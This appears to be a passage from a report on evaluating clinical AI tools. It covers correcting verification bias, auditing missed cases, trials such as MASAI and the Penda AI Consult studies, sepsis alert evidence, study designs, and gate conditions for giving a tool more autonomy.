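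Usually doctors check a few of the unflagged patients too, and a method from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes uses these to estimate the rest. It takes the share of checked patients who turned out to be ill, separately for flagged and unflagged patients, and applies each share to everyone in that group:

corrected sensitivity = (F × p) / (F × p + U × m)

F is the number of flagged patients, and p is the share of checked flagged patients who were ill. U is the number of unflagged patients, and m is the share of checked unflagged patients who were ill.

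*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 people scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have cancer. Counting only people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people in each group to the whole group, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. By this estimate, the scan found 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The correction also raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

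The method assumes that the decision to check a patient depended only on the tool's result. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that nobody can test this assumption with the data at hand. If doctors chose the 40 people because they had a lump, those people were probably more likely to have cancer than the other 360, and the correction overestimates the misses. De Groot and colleagues also describe multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result from everything known about the patient, but it can't account for doctors' unrecorded reasons for checking someone. A hospital can make the assumption true by choosing at random which unflagged patients to check.

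Small numbers are harder to deal with. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one cancer among the 40 instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also simulated a study of 5,000 patients that checked only 10%, mostly those with high scores. Its AUC estimate was about as precise as one from a study of 100 patients who were all checked. This problem gets worse as tools improve, because a good tool misses few patients.

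### Auditing the cases the tool did not flag

The most direct way to find misses is to pick unflagged cases at random and have an expert review them. With a 10% sample, the expert would review 962 cases for tool A and expect to find one miss. For tool B, the expert would review 968 and expect to find four. The formula then gives the right sensitivities, 95% and 80%.

Chance can easily distort the comparison. The expert has about a one in nine chance of finding at least as many misses for A as for B, and a 35% chance of finding none for A. Finding none would still be compatible with about 28 misses among all of A's unflagged patients. The hospital could review half of the unflagged cases instead and expect to find 5 misses for A and 20 for B. But at ten minutes a record, even the 10% sample for one tool takes about 160 hours.

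A random audit can also miss cases. Auditors can't find what the record doesn't contain, such as a symptom nobody asked about. A patient whose data never reached the tool won't appear in its log, so the sample should come from the hospital's list of patients instead. As in a silent trial, the auditors should not know the tool's output, so it is better to mix flagged and unflagged cases.

The hospital can find more misses with the same effort by reviewing more of the risky cases. Suppose 24 of tool B's 40 misses are among the 10% of unflagged patients with the highest scores. An expert who reviews 500 of these patients and 500 of the other unflagged patients can expect to find about 13 misses, compared with 4 in a purely random sample of 1,000. The hospital must then estimate the total misses in each group separately and add the two estimates. If it applied the combined rate of 13 in 1,000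 to all the unflagged patients, it would estimate nearly 130 misses instead of 40.

The weakness of this design is that the expert is least likely to review patients whom the tool confidently rated as healthy. In the example, that group contains 16 misses, and the expert can expect to find only one. Each miss found there counts for about 17 patients, so the estimate changes sharply if the expert happens to find two or none. Choosing patients by something other than the tool's own score, such as age or a previous cancer, gives a better chance of finding the confident errors.

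American laboratories have audited negative results for decades. A technologist looks for abnormal cells on a cervical smear, and if the slide seems normal, a pathologist usually doesn't see it. Federal rules therefore require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that these staff read as negative. The sample must include random cases and, when possible, cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The technologists should not know which slides the laboratory will pick. The second examination has to come before the laboratory reports the result, so it protects the patients in the sample as well as measuring the technologists' accuracy.

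Which cases count as risky has changed with medical practice. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, reports that a checklist for laboratories now includes smears taken to follow up a positive test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A negative smear from such a patient is more likely to be wrong than one from a patient without the virus.

Rescreening finds few errors per slide. Much of the evidence comes from rapid rescreening, a quick second look at all or nearly all negative slides. Across 14 studies, it found an abnormality in 0.18% of slides and a high-grade abnormality, the kind most likely to become cancer, in 0.02%. One laboratory rapidly rescreened 285,841 negative smears, sent 7,650 for a full second examination and amended 228 reports, or about one for every 34 full examinations.

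Rapid rescreening misses more on each slide than a full examination does, but it finds more errors overall than fully examining a random 10% of slides, and it takes less effort. The same approach could be applied to software. If a quick look catches half of tool B's 40 misses, checking all 9,680 unflagged patients this way would find 20, while a perfect review of a tenth of them would find 4. This could work for images, which a radiologist can glance at, but it would be harder for a sepsis tool, because a reviewer needs time to read a patient's record.

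### Second models and later records

A second model can check every case for very little money. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that looked for errors in reports on 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed them. The checks uncovered clinically relevant findings that the radiologists had missed in 0.1% of the X-rays, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. A hospital could check another tool's output in the same way.

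The second model can reveal only what it detects itself, and two models trained on similar images may overlook the same things. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* provides evidence of this limit. It tested two versions of a mammography model on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a negative screen, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Testing only on cancers found at screening would therefore have shown an improvement, even though the newer version was no better at detecting the cancers that people had missed.

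A human second reader has some of the same weaknesses, because some lesions are hard for anyone to see. A different kind of test, such as MRI, can find cancers that are invisible on a mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial for women whose mammograms had been read as negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. The trial provides no data on women with lower scores, because they were not eligible.

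A hospital can also find missed cases by linking its tool's outputs to later diagnoses, return visits, admissions to intensive care and deaths. Researchers used later diagnoses in this way to count the cases missed by a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic records company. Linkage doesn't rely on an auditor to spot the miss, and it covers every patient except those who move away or go to another hospital. But a death certificate may give the wrong cause, and results take from days for sepsis to years for cancer.

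A later diagnosis doesn't prove that the tool made an error. The disease may have started after the test, or the test may have been unable to show it. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues therefore had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and class each woman's mammogram as a true negative, a false negative or one with minimal signs of cancer. Bramley and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of lung cancers do not show on a chest X-ray.

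Linkage can also introduce a less obvious bias. Flagged patients often get a thorough test, while the hospital waits to see whether the others come back, so it judges the two groups by different standards. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification bias. Their example is a study of whether an injured patient who can straighten the elbow is free of a fracture. Patients who couldn't straighten the elbow were meant to have an X-ray, and those who could got a phone call after 7 to 10 days. But 181 patients who could straighten it had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

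Follow-up may miss small fractures that heal without treatment, though arguably these don't matter. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. For an AI tool, a hospital could report how many unflagged patients had the disease on expert review and how many came to harm within a fixed period.

### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

Random assignment removes several of these problems. If researchers divide a large population at random, both halves should contain about the same number of cancers, and the same registry can follow both. Researchers can then compare misses without testing everyone whose result was negative. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used this design.

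In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. AI-supported reading cut the number of readings by about 44%.

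For the first analysis, a safety check covering 80,033 women, the researchers had required more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the AI group, 2.2% of women were called back for more tests, compared with 2.0% in the other group, and false positives were 1.5% in both. In the full trial, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group.

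Screening can detect more cancers without missing fewer, because it can find slow tumours that would never have caused illness while fast ones still get through. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

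| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (usually over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers not of the less aggressive luminal A type | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that condition. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%. The lower counts of large and aggressive tumours are encouraging, since missing these tumours does the most harm,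 but Gommers and colleagues report the counts only as descriptive results.

The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect harmless cancers, because sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, and every extra tumour found raises it. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have appeared at the next screening round, and finding them early may have helped. The trial's figures so far don't separate these from cancers that would never have caused harm.

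MASAI is strong evidence for replacing two readers with one when the software gives a low score. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test letting the software clear any on its own. The main result came out more than four years after the first women joined and applies to version 1.7 of the software, but the maker has since released version 2.1. A hospital can't wait four years before each decision, so it needs faster checks as well as linkage.

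### Chest X-rays that software calls normal

Several companies sell software that identifies normal chest X-rays, in the hope that radiologists could read them later or not at all. Storey, Chung and colleagues ran one such product silently for a year at five NHS hospital sites (*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, 2026). It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, about 20%. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97%, and its negative predictive value was 94%.

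That last figure implies that the software called about 750 X-rays normal that radiologists had reported as abnormal. But a language program had sorted the reports into normal and abnormal, and the researchers excluded 412 cases that it had labelled wrongly. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or overlapped with other structures. Most of the apparent misses were therefore labelling errors or findings of little consequence, and a simple count would have made the software look much more dangerous than it was.

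Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. For a hospital that wants to stop reading the X-rays the software calls normal, the better denominator is the 12,422 in that group, which gives a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. Even this is a minimum, because the experts reviewed only the X-rays on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, so they did not check for tumours that both had overlooked.

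In an earlier NHS evaluation, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), the software wrongly called 36 X-rays normal, and the auditing radiologists judged none of these errors clinically significant. The paper gives the error rate as 0.77% of all X-rays, but the errors made up nearly 4% of the roughly 935 X-rays the software called normal. The two studies' results are compatible, because at the later study's rate one would expect about two significant misses among 935 X-rays and would find none about one time in ten. The later study is the better guide because it is larger.

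The software's miss rate means little without a comparison, since radiologists also miss things. Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues compared the software with radiologists on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, and the Radiological Society of North America reported in 2024 that the software's misses were on average more severe. Software with the same miss rate as a hospital's radiologists could therefore do more harm, which is a reason to weight each miss by severity before comparing totals.

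### Why promotion hides more misses

Storey and colleagues could find the 31 misses because radiologists had read all 63,083 X-rays without seeing the software's output. If the hospitals had let the software report the X-rays it judged normal without a radiologist reading them, those 31 patients would have received a normal result, and the records would have shown no disagreement. Some would have come back months later with worse symptoms, perhaps to a different hospital.

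The same thing can happen on a ward. Suppose staff assess every patient on a fixed schedule while tool B is on trial, and notice 30 of the 40 ill patients it misses. The hospital then gives the tool more authority and drops the routine assessments for unflagged patients. The tool performs as before and still misses 40, but staff now notice only 8 of them. Known misses fall from 30 to 8, which looks like an improvement, while unnoticed misses rise from 10 to 32.

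The safeguard can weaken even without a formal change. Because of automation bias, staff who have come to trust the tool may look less closely at patients it hasn't flagged. Fewer patients may also get the blood test or scan that would have revealed a missed case. The correction for verification bias then relies on fewer test results, mostly from patients who already look ill.

A hospital should therefore start auditing unflagged cases before promotion, while it still has a figure from independent assessment for comparison, and continue at the same rate afterwards. It can do this by sending a random share of cases for a full reading by a person who can't see the tool's output. If the five sites had kept reading 5% of the X-rays that the software classified as normal, radiologists would have read about 620 of them a year instead of 12,422, which would have preserved most of the saving.

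They would also have found only one or two significant misses a year, far too few for anyone to notice if the rate doubled. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their audits, and forty groups of that size would together find about 60 significant misses a year. Someone would have to organise and pay for this. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on the British case, calls for robust surveillance after launch and notes that no framework yet settles who is accountable for the software's errors.

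## Measuring what changes in care

Finding an ill patient helps only if it changes the patient's treatment. A hospital can have a sensitive tool, audit its missed cases carefully and still see no difference in how patients fare. To learn whether the tool helps, the hospital has to measure what happens after the output appears.

### From output to benefit

An alert helps a patient only if it is correct and arrives before staff have acted. Someone must also see it, believe it and act on it, and the action must work.

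Suppose 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis and the alert has a sensitivity of 90%. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the patients remaining in the row above.

| Link | Share that passes | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the tool flags the patient | 90% | 900 |
| In time: staff have not yet started treatment | 60% | 540 |
| Seen: someone reads the alert | 80% | 432 |
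| Believed: the reader thinks it may be right | 70% | 302 |
| Acted on: treatment starts earlier | 80% | 242 |
| Effective: earlier treatment prevents a death | 5% | 12 |

The tool flags 900 patients and prevents 12 deaths. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would prevent only about one more death. Increasing the share of alerts that come in time from 60% to 80% would prevent four more.

The links also affect one another. Suppose the hospital lowers the alert threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% but causes so many false alarms that staff believe only half of the alerts. The number of deaths prevented then falls from 12 to 9.

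A risk model may also fail to improve survival if intensive care beds, referral routes or staff are scarce, according to *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review of computer simulations of care. A simulation can expose such a bottleneck before a trial. It represents patients arriving, waiting and being treated, and the researcher varies the number of beds or the share of recommendations that staff follow. The reviewers found at least 886 studies of decision-support tools, fewer than 3% of which had used this method. Because the results depend on the researcher's assumptions, simulation is better suited to ruling out hopeless plans than to proving that a plan will work.

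### Outcomes to record

An operational outcome is a measured result of using the tool in care. Recording at least one for each link helps a hospital find where the benefit is lost.

| Link | Outcomes to record |
|---|---|
| Correct | Alerts per true case; missed cases found by audit |
| In time | Hours between the alert and the first relevant test or drug order, including alerts that came after it |
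| Seen | Share of alerts that staff open, and how soon |
| Believed | Share of alerts that staff override, with their reasons |
| Acted on | Minutes from alert to treatment; share of alerts that change the plan |
| Effective | Complications, organ failure, days in intensive care, deaths |

The hospital must also count the harm to patients without the condition, such as needless antibiotics, and the work that the tool shifts to other people. An alert may save doctors from searching through records but send nurses to many more bedsides and give the laboratory more blood tests to process. A study that times only the doctors would record the time saved but miss this extra work. The simulation review found that studies rarely measured effects on the well-being of the people providing care.

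### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It issued alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

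The model did even worse at finding patients whom staff had overlooked. It flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly. Including patients without sepsis, it flagged 38 patients for each one it might have helped.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they did so. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

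Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its useful warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

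The new version is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%.

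The model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers summarise its repeated scores, which it recalculates for each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 31,951 stays in the Boston area, without adjusting it to local patients. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

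Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it fires, to spare staff from repeated alerts. In the Boston data, an eight-hour mute reduced the hourly AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts just as patients were becoming ill.

None of these studies shows whether the model saves lives. The four-system study was not designed to measure deaths, and the Boston staff never saw the alerts.

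### Sepsis alerts and deaths

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, has been studied for its effect on deaths. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two emergency departments from December 2022. The model marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of making a prediction, which reduces false alarms. Nurses received the alerts because doctors with up to 20 patients might not open the right record in time. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month. Nurses responded to over half of the alerts by saying they would tell a doctor immediately, and they left only 6% unanswered.

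The researchers compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers used a statistical model based on earlier trends, the season and patients' characteristics to estimate that 11.4% of the later group would have died without the tool. They credited the tool with reducing deaths by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 patients. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments rose from 48% to 53%.

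More than half of the estimated effect comes from the forecast. The observed fall of 0.8 percentage points would alone amount to about nine lives saved. The forecast's 95% interval was 9.8% to 13.0%, and the actual rate was only just outside it. Deaths fell significantly at one of the two sites and did not change significantly at the other.

The definition of sepsis may also have affected the result. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took blood cultures and gave antibiotics for several days, which an alert may prompt them to do. If staff started treating milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The published figures imply that sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths stayed at about three every four days. However, patients in the two periods were about equally ill when sepsis began, and the later period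 included a winter, when sepsis tends to be more common and more deadly.

The nurses had also received training on the tool, and their attention to sepsis may have mattered as much as the software. Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months, and they did not measure harm to patients who received antibiotics without having sepsis. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a language model that the San Diego group has since added to check for other diagnoses when COMPOSER is uncertain.

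A 2024 study by Amol Verma and colleagues compared wards with and without CHARTwatch, a tool that warns of patient deterioration, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. On the general medical wards that used it, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after the launch, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). On specialist wards without the tool, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, a relative risk of 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28), so something other than the tool may have caused part of the improvement. The intervals also overlap so much that chance could explain the difference between the wards.

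Randomised evidence on such alerts is limited. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. They also cite a small single-centre trial in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used Epic's sepsis score. That trial sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as to doctors or nurses, which may have helped patients benefit even though the model was weak. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on the San Diego study, notes that few clinical models are tested in randomised trials and even fewer show a meaningful benefit.

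### AI Consult in Kenya

Two large studies of AI Consult, the language-model assistant at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, had different results. The assistant reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and clinicians can ignore yellow. Red opens a warning that they must acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their plan.

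*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compared 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool would prevent one treatment error in about every 14 visits.

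These gains depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians received training but little follow-up, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, although one group could not see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

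One death shows why it matters whether staff see an alert. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not display reliably in the early weeks.

The reduction in rated errors did not clearly make patients healthier. When Penda phoned patients about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the non-AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits also took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

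The error ratings have weaknesses too. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, that made patient outcomes its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of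 physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. But the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and adjusting for clinic and clinician gave an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

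The notes again improved, as did the physicians' ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no incentives for use, so the main limitation may again have been how clinicians used good advice.

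Penda's high standard of care may have left little room for improvement, and the trial was too small to measure rare harms. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician, Njeri, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Her case shows that the tool can help, but finding out how often it helps and whether it causes other errors requires comparing care with and without it.

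### Ways to compare care with and without the tool

| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomised trial | Groups of patients, such as those of one clinician or ward, that chance assigns to have the tool or not | The tool has little influence on the groups without it | Before a full launch, if some groups can go without the tool throughout |
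| Stepped-wedge trial | Wards that switch to the tool on randomly chosen dates until all have it | The analysis can separate the tool's effect from other changes over time | When the hospital plans to launch everywhere but can't do so at once |
| Before-and-after study | The same wards before and after the launch | Nothing else changed, or the researchers can correct for it | Almost always, if earlier records are available |
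| Regression discontinuity | Patients just above and just below the alert threshold | Nothing except the alert changes at the threshold | When the threshold is fixed and many patients have scores close to it |

Researchers often randomise clinicians or wards because a clinician who learns from the tool on one patient will remember the lesson when treating the next. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests they had begun to avoid errors before the tool flagged them. If the same clinicians had treated the comparison patients, those patients would have benefited too, and the tool would have seemed less useful than it was.

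Clustering increases the number of patients a trial needs, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The number grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The Kenyan trial was planned with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.006. At that design effect, the planned 9,000 patients would give as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

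In a stepped-wedge trial, a hospital with eight wards might switch on the tool in two wards every two months, in random order. Every ward gets the tool eventually, which makes the trial easier to accept. But more wards have the tool in the later months, so if deaths fall in spring, analysts who don't adjust for changes over time will credit the tool. The tool's effect may also grow as staff gain experience or shrink as they tire of alerts, and analysts must allow for this. The hospital also can't easily change the software during the trial.

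A before-and-after study is the cheapest design and the easiest to get wrong, because a new sepsis policy, a milder flu season or a change in who comes to the hospital can look like an effect of the tool. A comparison ward without the tool, as in the CHARTwatch study, helps if outcomes in both wards would have followed the same trend had neither used it.

*DEPLOYR* suggests regression discontinuity for tools that show an alert only above a certain score. If the threshold is 60, patients who score 59 and 61 should be almost equally ill, but only the second group sets off an alert. A sudden drop in deaths at 60 would be evidence that alerts help. The result applies only to patients near the threshold and is weak evidence about those who score 95. The design fails if staff can see the score, or if another rule, such as a transfer to intensive care, starts at the same score. Scores that update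 every 15 minutes also weaken the comparison, because a patient at 59 may reach 61 within the hour.

The software can also randomize whether to show an output for each patient. This gives the most precise comparison for a given number of patients, but it best suits tools from which clinicians learn little. Comparing alerts that staff followed with alerts they ignored gives much weaker evidence, because staff are more likely to follow an alert when the patient looks ill.

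### How an accurate prediction can cause harm

A model can predict patients' outcomes well and still make them worse when doctors use it to choose treatment, as Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues argued in 2025.

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 cancer patients, 100 with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Within a year, 60 of the patients with fast-growing tumours die, as do 20 of those with slow-growing ones. A model trained on these records correctly gives fast-growing tumours a 60% risk of death and slow-growing ones a 20% risk. Doctors see the 60% risk, decide that radiotherapy is futile for patients with fast-growing tumours and stop offering it to them. Without it, 90 of every 100 such patients die within a year.

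| | Everyone treated | Patients with fast-growing tumours untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 with fast-growing tumours | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among 100 with slow-growing tumours | 20 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Radiotherapy was saving 30 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors needed to know how much it would help each patient, but the model predicted only how likely patients were to die with it. When doctors withheld radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours because the model rated them high-risk, 30 more of every 100 died. The model's AUC rose because its high-risk patients now died more often.

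A calibration check would reveal the problem in this case, since the model predicts a 60% risk of death and 90% of these patients die. But if the developer then retrains the model on the new records, it will predict a 90% risk for these patients and make treatment look even more futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its launch has not changed outcomes, and so was no use for choosing treatment.

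A helpful alert can lower a tool's measured accuracy because, as in a silent trial, treatment that prevents the predicted event makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Accuracy after launch can also rise when a tool does harm, so determining whether the tool helps or harms patients requires comparing care with and without it.

### When outcomes are slow or rare

Many developers and hospitals object that patient outcomes are an impractical test. Deaths are rare in primary care and may come years after a cancer is missed. They also depend on the patient's other illnesses, on poverty and on what happens after the visit, none of which the software controls. The Kenyan trial had enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but it would have needed more than four times as many to detect a fall to 1.5%. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting differences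 in rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take over 100,000 patients. By the time such a trial ended, the clinics would probably be using a different model.

The objection is sound for many tools, and it is a reason to use intermediate outcomes, which come sooner and vary less for unrelated reasons. The MASAI screening trial, for example, counted interval cancers instead of waiting for deaths. But an intermediate outcome is a good substitute only if other evidence shows that improving it makes patients better off.

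The link between changes in care and patients' outcomes is often weaker than it seems. Boussina and colleagues note that older sepsis alerts sometimes led to faster antibiotics or more blood tests without improving outcomes. In Kenya, better treatment plans did not produce a clear fall in treatment failure. Some measures can even make worse care look better. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that took fewer visits elsewhere as a sign of good care might have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

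Time to antibiotics is a reasonable intermediate outcome for a sepsis alert, because treatment works better when it starts early. However, the evidence for that comes from patients who had sepsis, and most patients who set off an alert do not have it. A hospital that uses this measure should also count how many patients without an infection received antibiotics, since an alert that made doctors treat everyone sooner would also shorten time to antibiotics.

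## Building the promotion gate

After a hospital measures a tool's severe errors, missed cases and results in care, it has to decide whether the figures justify a promotion. Before it sees the figures, it should set a gate, which is the set of conditions the tool must meet to get more authority or lighter checks.

### Seven conditions

Suppose a clinic's software proposes repeat prescriptions, and a doctor approves each one before it takes effect. The clinic is considering letting the software issue repeat prescriptions immediately, with a doctor reviewing them the next day. The gate for this change might look like this (the figures are invented).

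| Condition | Example | Stage that can supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No breach of a hard stop | The software never proposes a drug to which the record lists a dangerous allergy | Retrospective tests on made-up records, then every later stage |
| An upper limit on severe errors | The rate is almost certainly below 1 in 1,000, counting errors that doctors intercepted | Silent operation or review before effect, if experts judge the outputs |
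| An audited miss rate | In a random audit, fewer than 1 in 200 completed renewals should have gone to a doctor | Silent operation or review before effect |
| Results by subgroup | Each drug type, and patients with kidney disease, meet the same limits | Silent operation, if it includes enough of these patients |
| Operational outcomes | Patients get their drugs sooner, with no more emergency visits | Review before effect, because outputs must influence care |
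| Reviewer capacity | At the expected volume, doctors catch at least 80% of planted errors | Review before effect |
| A tested off switch | Staff can stop the software within ten minutes and handle the day's renewals by hand | Silent operation for the technical part, review before effect for the staff |

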